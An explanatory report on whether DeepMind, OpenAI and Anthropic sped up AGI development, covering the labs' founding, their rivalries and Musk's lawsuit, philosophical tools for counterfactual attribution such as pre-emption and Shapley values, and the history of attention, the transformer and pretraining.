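# Would AGI development have moved as fast without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic?

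## The labs, their rivals and the dispute

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). DeepMind began in London in 2010, OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 and Anthropic, also in San Francisco, in 2021. The founders of each gave the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for building it. They expected someone to build it anyway and wanted whoever did to be careful. Here, a "safety-motivated lab" means a developer whose founders stated this motive, regardless of how the company behaved.

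People who share the founders' worries disagree about whether the labs have helped. Critics say the labs started the race towards human-level AI, or at least sped it up. Defenders reply that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Chinese firms and others would have reached the same point at about the same time. The disagreement is about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the labs.

### Basic terms

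Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary somewhat. OpenAI (2015) imagined systems reaching "human performance on virtually every intellectual task" in its founding statement. In a charter drafted in 2018, the company described systems that "outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work". This definition requires AI to exceed human performance, but only at work with economic value.

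A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It is a neural network, which means its behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right fragments more likely. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps with that. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that people would rate highly. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time it appears.

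### DeepMind and its sale to Google

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as he recalled in a post for DeepMind (2019). Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence two years earlier. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), the founders believed they were the right people to protect the world from the risks of AI because they understood those risks. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this, since the aim was to "mitigate the downsides" of the technology, not to stop or pause it. Hassabis also had motives besides safety. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, describes him as seeing himself as a pure scientist and valuing knowledge for its own sake.

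The investor Peter Thiel supplied £1.4m of the £2m that DeepMind raised early on, according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*. In 2009 Thiel had said he was less worried about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence accelerates beyond ours, taking too long to arrive.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. 1843 puts the price at $600 million, and R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) puts it at about $500 million. Google co-founder Larry Page agreed to a "safety council". Its members included Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, whom Hassabis had met through Thiel's circle. According to R&D World, the council met once and Musk came away thinking it worthless.

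DeepMind's influence is hard to separate from Google's. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and in April 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind. Any claim about a world without DeepMind depends on whether Google would have spent the same money on other researchers or hired the same researchers under another name. Removing Google instead would also take away the funding for most of DeepMind's work.

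### OpenAI as a counterweight

The public record on OpenAI's founders is unusually full because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the company made their emails public. Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives* (2024) collects these emails and others that OpenAI published.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Altman therefore proposed the project in the belief that AI would be developed with or without it.

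Musk testified in 2026 that conversations with Page persuaded him of the need for a nonprofit developer, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. In Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he says that OpenAI would not exist if Page had not called him a "speciesist", someone who puts humans ahead of possibly sentient machines. Readers of the *OpenAI Email Archives* disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought that the outcome had been finely balanced and that a clearer conversation between the two men might have prevented the harm. Another guessed that any number of other complaints about Google could have had the same effect, since people like Musk and Altman tend to want to do the most important thing themselves. The emails lend the second view some support, because Altman's proposal does not mention Page and reads as if he would have looked for another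 backer.

The founders were less pointed in public. Their statement of 11 December 2015 did not mention Google, and promised to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without the need for a financial return. It named Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted that day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's website now has "as possible". The statement also announced $1 billion in commitments. Brockman and Altman had been thinking of $100 million until Musk objected that this would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending".

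OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind began as soon as OpenAI launched. On the morning of the announcement, Altman passed on word that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked to raise salaries. Brockman later recorded that each member of the founding team got a raise of $100,000 a year the day after the launch. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The fear was partly about who would hold power. In September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control, Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared his concern that Hassabis might create one, and so did not want a structure that would let Musk do it instead.

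Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he said there was zero probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and that it needed billions of dollars a year. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. It said in a draft announcement that it had not managed to raise enough money as a nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

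Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She seemed to think an appeal would struggle, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), but Musk announced one. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so the court made no finding on OpenAI's purpose or whether it had strayed from it. Musk presented OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and OpenAI's lawyers likewise defended its restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind.

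### Anthropic

Anthropic came out of OpenAI more directly than OpenAI had come out of DeepMind, because its founders were OpenAI employees. Dario Amodei, who had led research there, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. They presented it as a safety and research company. They reasoned that much safety research needs frontier models, and that a careful developer at the frontier can influence how the others behave. Anthropic's sympathisers have since disagreed about whether it kept to that plan and how it affected the race.

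Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, links the three foundings in a single account. As reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, he says Hassabis meant to build AGI first, with Google's resources, and then use the lead to work on safety. Musk, Altman and Sutskever did not trust him with that much power, so they founded OpenAI, and some of its staff later left to form Anthropic. Kokotajlo was not at OpenAI in 2015 and relies on the same emails as everyone else. The emails support his claim that OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis, but they are poor evidence of what Hassabis intended because his competitors wrote them.

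### The outside developers

In this report, an outside developer is anyone else able to build large models. Google Brain, started in 2011, is the most important for the early years. Facebook, now Meta, had a laboratory called FAIR. Microsoft and Amazon run very large cloud data centres, and Nvidia designs most of the chips in them. The Chinese developers include Baidu, Alibaba and the younger companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Musk's xAI, founded in 2023 and since bought by SpaceX, is also an outside developer, although it might not have existed without OpenAI.

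Some of these companies had far more computing equipment than the safety-motivated labs. In July 2017 Sutskever, a competitor, guessed that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which neural networks train) and FAIR 15,000 to 20,000. He also guessed that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go. Half a year later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the universities that came next had 20 to 30 each.

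The table sets the main events before ChatGPT side by side.

| Year | DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Outside developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind | |
| 2011 | | Google starts Google Brain |
| 2014 | DeepMind becomes part of Google | Google pays for it |
| 2015 | Altman, Musk and others announce OpenAI | |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | |
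| 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers train systems on human preferences, an early form of RLHF | Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind modern language models |
| 2018 | OpenAI trains its first GPT language model | Google releases BERT, another model built on the transformer |
| 2019 | OpenAI opens its for-profit arm | Microsoft invests in OpenAI |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind | |
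| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | Google demonstrates a chatbot, LaMDA, without releasing it to the public |
| 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT on 30 November | |

ChatGPT was a language model OpenAI trained with RLHF to hold a conversation, and anyone could use it free online. Within five days, Altman announced that it had reached a million users. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after the launch, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they had seen. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman recalls that the world took notice of ChatGPT, and that after the next model, GPT-4, AGI "was no longer a crazy thing to consider". At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

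### The dispute

Those who blame the labs point out that each lab helped lead to the next. Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk and Altman, OpenAI gathered the people who would later start Anthropic, and ChatGPT showed every large company that a market existed. A commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* accuses Musk of "dramatically heating up the race for AGI" and says DeepMind had no real competition until then. Another accepts that AI will come but argues that a person still should not hasten it. The founders' own writings are strong evidence of their motives, but the evidence that they sped up AGI development is weaker. That one lab led to the next does not show that nobody else would have done the same work, and the claim that DeepMind lacked competitors is hard to reconcile with what Google Brain and FAIR already had.

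The best early statements of the view that the race was coming anyway are in the same correspondence. Sutskever argued in 2017 that the oldest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed fast enough computers; given the hardware, "the right algorithms will be found". Karpathy wrote in January 2018 that computing power, data and infrastructure drove progress, and that a rival could copy any published advance almost at once. He also warned that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google "for free". If they were right, AGI is overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes, each sufficient without the others, and removing the three labs would change little. But much the same reasoning led Musk to write OpenAI off in 2018, and he was wrong. Google had the chips, the researchers and a working chatbot, but it was OpenAI that released ChatGPT. Resources seem to determine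 who can build something more than who will build it or when.

Others concede that the labs brought AGI forward but argue that they also made its development more careful. Suleyman's remark about mitigating the downsides fits this view, as does OpenAI's pledge, repeated in its 2019 draft announcement, to merge with a like-minded organisation if that would avoid a competitive race. In *Ten years* Altman defends "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing early versions so that society can adapt while the technology is still weak, and says that it has become the industry standard. He is not a neutral source, and if he is right about the standard, that is clearer evidence of OpenAI's influence over other companies than of any gain in safety. Critics also say that the early release he counts as a precaution started the commercial rush, so a defender of this view has to say how much added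 care would make up for a year of lost time.

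## How the choice of comparison decides the verdict

A claim that the labs sped up AGI compares two dates. One is the date on which the field reached some milestone, and the other is the date on which it would have reached the same milestone without the labs. Acceleration is the difference between them:

acceleration = date without the labs − actual date

If OpenAI released a popular chatbot in November 2022 and the next company would have released one in November 2023, OpenAI accelerated popular chatbots by one year. If a technology would have arrived earlier without the labs, they slowed the field. AGI has no agreed arrival date, so both the actual date and the date without the labs are estimates.

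Estimating when AI would have reached a milestone without the labs requires a baseline, an imagined history to compare with the real one. Anyone who builds a baseline has to decide what to remove from real history, which milestone to date and how everyone else responds to the gap. It is easy to switch baselines without noticing. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, a LessWrong post defending OpenAI, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2023) used two in one sentence. He praised OpenAI's public testimony as helpful compared with a world in which the company made its testimony or products less accessible, and also "relative to OpenAI not existing at all". OpenAI still employs its researchers in the first world, while in the second they work somewhere else, perhaps at Google.

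### What to remove

Many philosophers explain causes through counterfactuals, so they know this problem well. David Lewis, whose 1973 paper made the approach popular, held that a cause must make a difference "from what would have happened without it", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes him. His method was to hold the past fixed until just before the event and then change as little as possible. For OpenAI, this means keeping everything up to December 2015, including Google's purchase of DeepMind and the founders' distrust of Google, and then supposing, for example, that the founders failed to get funding. Altman and Musk would still have wanted a rival to Google and might have found another way to start one.

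Lewis excluded backtracking from judgements about causes. Backtracking means assuming that if an event had not happened, the things that led to it would have been different too. People are often tempted to argue, for example, that if OpenAI had never existed, its founders cannot have feared Google, so perhaps nobody was worrying about AI at all, and Anthropic would not exist either. This usually makes OpenAI's effect on the pace of development look larger, because the comparison removes more than OpenAI. How history would have gone without the founders' fears may still be of interest, but the answer measures the effect of those fears and not of the company.

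Even with the past held fixed, it can be hard to say what would have happened instead. *Counterfactuals and Causation* (Collins, Hall and Paul, 2004) gives the example of two people, Billy and Suzy, who talk from noon to half past twelve. Without that conversation, they might have talked about something else, talked an hour later or sat and read. We naturally assume they would have done something normal for them. For a machine-learning researcher, that would be another job in machine learning. Yet many claims about a world without the labs implicitly assume that their staff would be missing too.

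People who argue about the labs use at least five baselines.

| Baseline | What stays in place | Effect on the estimated acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| One lab never exists and its staff take other jobs | The other two labs, the outside developers and nearly all the researchers | Lowest, often close to zero |
| None of the three exists but their staff stay in the field | The outside developers, with more researchers to hire | Higher, because the labs can no longer stand in for one another |
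| The founders never enter AI | The outside developers and most of the people the founders later hired | Higher again, because the founders' own ideas and leadership go too |
| The labs exist but do not build ever larger models or release products | The labs, their staff and their safety research | High, because the staff are not available to competitors |
| There is no AI safety movement | The outside developers, without the people who urged caution | Highest in critics' accounts, but it could go either way |

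The fourth baseline can give a larger estimate of acceleration than a baseline without the labs. A lab that hires excellent researchers but declines to race keeps them away from companies that would race, which they could have joined if the lab had never existed. This effect depends on the researchers staying. Some left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and a lab that refused to build large models would probably lose the people who most wanted to build them.

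If the comparison is a world without the whole safety movement, so much changes that it is unclear whether development would have been faster or slower. The founders would have lacked their stated reason for starting the labs, and some of the early work on RLHF, which safety researchers did, would be missing. But the movement's slowing effects would be gone too, including campaigns for regulation and the scruples of people who stayed out of the field because they thought it dangerous.

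Lewis (1986), *Postscripts to "Causation"*, discusses a similar case, in which an economic depression causes a wave of bankruptcies. Many of the bankrupt firms had come into existence because of the depression, so when we imagine history without it, it is unclear whether to suppose that they exist anyway. The further we depart from real history, Lewis wrote, "the more we lose control over our counterfactuals". His remedy was to break the large event into parts and ask which part caused which bankruptcy. Similarly, it is easier to say what would have happened if OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 in 2020, or had not released ChatGPT in 2022, than if OpenAI had never existed. The answers to these narrower questions are more reliable, but we cannot simply add them up to answer the broader one.

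### Which milestone, and what everyone else does

The labs may have brought one milestone forward by years and another by weeks, so the verdict depends on which milestone is chosen. Some people ask how much sooner the first very large language model arrived, while others ask about the first chatbot with a mass audience, the first model as capable as GPT-4, or AGI. A critic and a defender can reach different verdicts and both be right if the critic is judging by the chatbot and the defender by AGI.

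If OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months later, its researchers would have kept working on GPT-4 in the meantime. If GPT-4 had still come out on its actual date, the public would have learned later what language models could do, but the models themselves would not have been delayed. AGI would have been delayed only to the extent that investors, recruits and competitors actually acted on ChatGPT during those three months.

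Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, other companies' responses could have shortened or lengthened any delay. Investors might have given competitors the money they gave to OpenAI, and competitors might have hired its staff, but without a rival to fear they might also have taken their time. The gap between a leader's product and the next company's is therefore a poor measure of acceleration. A fast follower, meaning a developer that reproduces a leader's advance soon after seeing it work, might release its version four months after the leader. It might have needed years without a leader to show that the product was possible and that customers wanted it, and to give it a strong reason to hurry.

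### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Defenders of the labs often say that AGI is overdetermined. In his postscripts, Lewis used the more exact term "redundant causes". Two events are redundant causes of a third if all three happen, either cause alone would still have been followed by the effect, and the effect would not have happened if neither cause had. He divided such cases into two kinds according to whether the causes are on a par.

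In overdetermination, as Lewis used the word, several causes have an equal claim to have produced the effect. If eight soldiers in a firing squad shoot a man at the same moment, no bullet has a better claim than another to have killed him. In pre-emption, one cause produces the effect while the other is held in reserve or arrives too late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins who aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, does not. Philosophers call this early pre-emption. In late pre-emption, the second cause keeps going. Collins and colleagues describe a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, and Suzy's gets there first.

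The AI race looks more like pre-emption, where one cause acts before another can, than like a firing squad, where several act at once, because one company usually gets there first. If a competitor carries on anyway, its later finish date gives some idea of how long the delay would have been without the leader, although the leader's success may have sped the competitor up. If the competitor instead drops its project because the leader has already done the work, there is no finish date to compare, and a historian who looks only at finished products would wrongly conclude that nobody else was close.

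Pre-emption also explains why the two sides often misunderstand each other. Suzy's throw broke the window, even though the window would have broken without it. In the same way, OpenAI can have caused the boom in chatbots even if a similar boom would have come without it. It is also a mistake to confuse guaranteeing an outcome with causing it, and Collins and colleagues criticize older theories of causation for doing so. Google's chips and researchers may have guaranteed that someone would eventually release a capable chatbot, but that does not make Google the cause of ChatGPT. One commenter on Critch's post quoted a friend who distinguished between the good effects of a company's actions and the effects that would not have happened otherwise. Critics who argue that DeepMind led to OpenAI and OpenAI to Anthropic need to make the same distinction.

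Some of the disagreement depends on what counts as the same event. Lewis considers a man whom you shoot dead on Tuesday, but whom another gunman would have killed on Wednesday. Lewis thought there was no fixed answer to whether you caused the man's death or only changed its date, because it depends on how "fragile" we take the death to be, meaning how far it could have differed in time or manner and still have been the same death. Similarly, the labs are at most redundant causes of AGI if its arrival in 2030 and its arrival in 2040 count as the same event, but they may be ordinary causes of the earlier arrival if the two count as different events.

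Lewis warned against making events too fragile, which means treating an event as a different one if its timing or details change slightly. A man who eats a large dinner before some poisoned chocolates dies slightly later than he would have on an empty stomach, but nobody would call the dinner a cause of his death. If any change in timing were enough to make something a cause, everyone who ever fixed a bug in a machine-learning program would be a cause of AGI. Measuring how much time each person's work saved avoids this problem, because we can say that one person moved the date by minutes and another by months without deciding which of them caused AGI.

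When causes are redundant, "someone else would have done it" can be true of each lab separately but false of all of them together. If two assassins set out to kill a dictator, and the second would have fired if the first had not, each can truthfully say that the dictator would have died anyway, but he would have lived if both had stayed at home. Similarly, if OpenAI and Anthropic would each have done the other's work, each has this excuse separately, but it doesn't excuse them jointly. To excuse all three safety-motivated labs together, a defender has to point to somebody outside the group, such as Google without DeepMind, or Meta. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

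### Sharing out four years

As an invented example, suppose that Google, working alone, would reach some milestone in 2026, Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2022. Suppose also, for now, that none of them affects how fast the others work. OpenAI gets there first, so the actual date is 2022.

If OpenAI alone were removed, Anthropic would reach the milestone in 2023, a delay of one year. Removing Anthropic alone would cause no delay. Removing both would leave Google to reach it, with a delay of four years. The separate delays add up to only one year, so three of the four years seem attributable to neither company.

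Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that this kind of result makes simple counterfactuals misleading when several actors are involved. The simple method takes the value of the world with an actor and subtracts the value of the world without it. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups share what they achieve together. Loosely, as EA Forum's *Shapley values* explains, it is the average of an actor's counterfactual impact over all the ways in which the group could have assembled. In symbols, the share of participant i is

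φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

n is the number of participants, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. v(S) is the number of years by which group S is ahead of Google alone, so the second bracket is the number of years i adds by joining S. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two participants, there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

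| Order of joining | OpenAI adds | Anthropic adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, then Anthropic | 4 years (2026 to 2022) | 0 years |
| Anthropic, then OpenAI | 1 year (2023 to 2022) | 3 years (2026 to 2023) |
| Average | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

A shortcut gives the same numbers. Either lab could have brought the date forward from 2026 to 2023, so each gets credit for half of those three years. Only OpenAI could have brought it forward from 2023 to 2022, so it gets all the credit for that year.

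The shares now add up to four years. Shapley values always add up to the total, and they give equal credit to participants who contribute equally. Even so, *Shapley values* (Pinsent, 2023), an introduction to the method, notes that there is no mathematically "correct" way to assign credit. No possible history contains a delay of 2.5 years. A regulator who could close only OpenAI would want to know that this delays AGI by one year, or by four if the regulator could close both labs. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit or blame afterwards, but it does not predict what happens if a participant leaves.

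The result also depends on who counts as a participant. The example treats Google as part of the background. Suppose instead that Google is a third participant, and that without any of the three, university researchers would have reached the milestone in 2030. The formula now divides eight years, giving about 3.8 to OpenAI, 2.8 to Anthropic and 1.3 to Google. OpenAI's share has risen by more than a year although it has done nothing different. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley values II*, accepts that the method has its own puzzles, including cases where the value of an action is ambiguous.

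A more practical difficulty is how much information the method needs. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) discuss charities whose benefits arrive only when enough donors contribute. They grant that the Shapley value could in principle handle such cases, but say that it needs far more information than anyone has. The AI race is no easier, because three labs and five outside developers make 256 possible combinations, each with its own date, and we have observed only one of them.

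The example has so far assumed that Anthropic would exist without OpenAI. If Anthropic exists only because OpenAI did, removing OpenAI removes both and delays the milestone to 2026, a delay of four years instead of one. Removing Anthropic still causes no delay. OpenAI's Shapley value rises to the full four years, because Anthropic can no longer add anything without OpenAI.

This is a smaller version of Lewis's question about the bankrupt firms, and it matters a great deal for the real companies. Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI, but they might have come together somewhere else, perhaps inside Google. Our assumption about that can determine whether the estimate is one year or four, before we examine any models. Similarly, if OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, then removing DeepMind in 2010 amounts to removing all three labs.

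### Two toy worlds

The example took its dates as given. A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* discussed at length where such dates come from, and described two deliberately unrealistic worlds.

In one scenario a commenter described, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, and no company can change that date. OpenAI can still bring earlier stages of development forward. It spends more than others would on an early language model, so the world sees GPT-3 and GPT-4 sooner and has longer to study them. This makes AGI development more gradual. The commenter concluded that OpenAI's work on more capable models is purely beneficial in this scenario.

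In the other world, computing power is irrelevant and AGI depends on a series of ideas, which researchers find roughly in order. The transformer and RLHF are two such steps, and the commenter also counted the decision to build a much larger model, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 and GPT-3. A lab that takes one of these steps early brings AGI forward both directly and by showing others what is possible. On this view, OpenAI deserves little credit for alerting the public to AI through ChatGPT, because someone would have taken that step eventually and the public would have been alarmed then.

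The commenter stressed that neither world is real, since better ideas can make up for less computing power and vice versa. But the commenter thought our world was closer to the one where progress depends on ideas, and guessed that OpenAI had delayed progress by several years. Measuring how much progress has come from computing power and how much from better methods can help to place the real world between the two. These measurements can't settle the matter alone, because the amount of computing power available depends on investment as well as the price of chips. Chips may get cheaper at the same rate whatever OpenAI does, but a company that persuades investors to pay for a hundred times as many chips reaches a given amount of computing power years before falling prices alone would have allowed. The first toy world leaves out this effect, which may be the labs' most important one.

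Another participant questioned whether the lost years were worth much. If most safety research done before language models was wasted, because researchers did not yet know what advanced AI would look like, then useful preparation begins only when language models arrive. Suppose that OpenAI moved capable language models from 2025 to 2022 and AGI from 2033 to 2032. AGI would arrive a year earlier, but the time to prepare would grow from eight years to ten. The argument fails if the gap between language models and AGI is fixed, and a participant in the same exchange guessed that it more or less is, because language models are useful enough to drive the development of AGI. In that case, getting language models three years earlier would also bring AGI three years earlier, with no extra time to prepare.

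### How certain is the replacement?

In 2023, critics of Anthropic made the more general objection that "others would have done it anyway" assumes far too much knowledge of a world nobody has seen. Even if a competitor would probably have done the same work soon, the expected delay can be large. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a competitor would have done it one year later and a 30 per cent chance that it would have taken five years, the expected delay is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 years. Saying only that a competitor would probably have got there soon leaves out the five-year case, which accounts for 1.5 of those 2.2 years.

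The critics also pointed out that one more serious competitor draws in others. Investors see that a newcomer can catch up and become more willing to back the next one, and the leader comes under pressure to release products sooner. In the invented example, Google reaches the milestone in 2026 whether or not it has rivals. If Google would have waited until 2028 without rivals, removing both labs delays the milestone by six years instead of four. Such effects are hard to calculate in advance, and leaving them out makes every lab look easier to replace than it was.

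Others reply that economic fundamentals outweigh the choices of any one company. Chips were getting cheaper, useful software makes money, and several companies could afford to build very large models. One commenter on Critch's post thought that hype and funding were inevitable once research had reached a certain point. People who take this view suspect that critics count the same acceleration several times, crediting it separately to OpenAI, Microsoft's money, Google's hesitation and the transformer, so that the total exceeds the acceleration that actually occurred.

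The complaint about double counting is fair, but it still leaves room for individual companies to matter. Suppose a hundred independent causes each push a year's AI investment up or down by $10 billion. Many of them cancel out, so the total typically differs from its average by about $100 billion, rather than the $1 trillion it would be if they all pushed the same way. Many causes can therefore each have a large effect without adding up to an absurd total. However, this calculation assumes the causes are independent, and the critics' main point is that they are not.

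The two sides also disagree about whether a head start grows. Critics expect an earlier product to bring forward investment, chip orders and recruitment, so that releasing a chatbot three months earlier brings AGI forward by more than three months. Defenders answer that all these things were going to happen at some point before AGI, and that bringing each of them forward by three months brings AGI forward by three months at most. Their argument holds if the steps follow one another at a fixed pace, but not if the early money pays for work that speeds up later steps, such as building AI systems that help design their successors.

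## Where the transformer came from and who used it

A modern language model combines a network design (the transformer), a training method (pretraining) and enormous size. Different groups supplied these, so without the safety-motivated labs, one might have arrived on time and another years late. The transformer is the easiest to trace because it came out of a short line of research on machine translation.

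### From translation to the transformer

By 2014 several groups were trying to translate with a single neural network in two halves. An encoder read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, since a fifty-word sentence got no more room than a five-word one. All three worked at universities, in Bremen and Montreal.

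Their remedy, now called attention, keeps a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before the decoder writes a word, it scores each source word for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. For output word i it then works from a weighted sum:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the list for source word j, and αᵢⱼ is the weight on it. The network learns how to score while it learns the rest of the task. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put the most weight on "Area" first and then worked backwards, as French word order requires. Attention raised the score on English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. An older phrase-based system scored higher, at 33.3, on the same test.

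The new networks were also slow to train. Both halves were recurrent, which means they had to finish processing each word in a sentence before starting the next. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reported that training one model took seven to ten days. DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S were translation networks without recurrence, but they needed more operations to relate words that were further apart.

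Jakob Uszkoreit of Google proposed dropping recurrence and relying on attention alone. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues named the resulting design the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). All eight authors did the work at Google Brain or Google Research, not at DeepMind.

In a transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a word's query with the key of every word in the text, and the better the match, the more of that other word's value it mixes in. For all words at once, the calculation is

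Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values, and softmax turns each word's scores into weights that add up to one. Dividing by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from growing so large that the network learns very slowly. The original transformer made eight such comparisons in parallel in each layer. It also added a code for each word's position, because the comparison ignores word order.

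None of these comparisons depends on the result of another, so a transformer layer needs a constant number of sequential steps however long the text is, while a recurrent layer needs n steps for n words. In training, the computer already has the whole text, so a graphics processor, which does thousands of multiplications at once, can work on every word at the same time. A transformer layer also needs less arithmetic for short texts. With n words and d numbers per word, the work grows as n²d in a transformer layer and as nd² in a recurrent one, so for a fifty-word sentence with 512 numbers per word, the transformer layer does about a tenth as much work as the recurrent layer. But doubling a text's length quadruples the work of comparing its words.

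The larger of Google's two main models scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, over two points above the previous best, and 41.8 on English-to-French. Google trained it for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The previous best French score, 41.3, came from several Facebook models combined, which had needed about fifty times as many operations. Many universities could afford eight processors, and Google published its code.

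When "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, OpenAI was eighteen months old and Anthropic did not exist. DeepMind had at most an indirect influence, through its ByteNet model, whose lead author is thanked in the paper for his comments. Without the three labs, the transformer would probably have appeared when it did, unless Google would have run its research very differently without DeepMind.

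### Pretraining before and after GPT-1

Most neural networks for language once learned from texts that people had labelled with the right answer, and each new task needed a new set of labelled texts. Pretraining a network to predict ordinary text reduces the need for labels, because the network learns a good deal about language in the process. At Google, Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word and then trained it further on labelled examples, a stage now called fine-tuning. In a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, this cut the error rate from 13.5 per cent to under 9. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) extended the approach to both halves of a translation network.

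ELMo and ULMFiT, both from early 2018, brought the method close to its modern form. ELMo grew out of work at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. In that work, *Semi-supervised sequence tagging with bidirectional language models*, Peters, Ammar and colleagues (2017) used pretrained models to help pick out names and phrases in sentences. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) built ELMo by pretraining one network to read forwards and another to read backwards, on about 30 million sentences. They fed the networks' internal numbers into existing systems for six tasks and set a new record on each. On a reading-comprehension test, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. But ELMo still needed a specially designed system for each task.

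Howard and Ruder (2018) introduced ULMFiT in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. They pretrained one network on 103 million words of Wikipedia and fine-tuned all of it for each task. On most of their six datasets, the error rate fell by 18 to 24 per cent. With only 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. Howard worked at fast.ai, a small research and teaching group, and Ruder at a research centre in Ireland, so the method did not need a large company's resources. They thought fine-tuning was not yet widely used only because researchers did not know how to do it well, and they expected better language models to improve the results.

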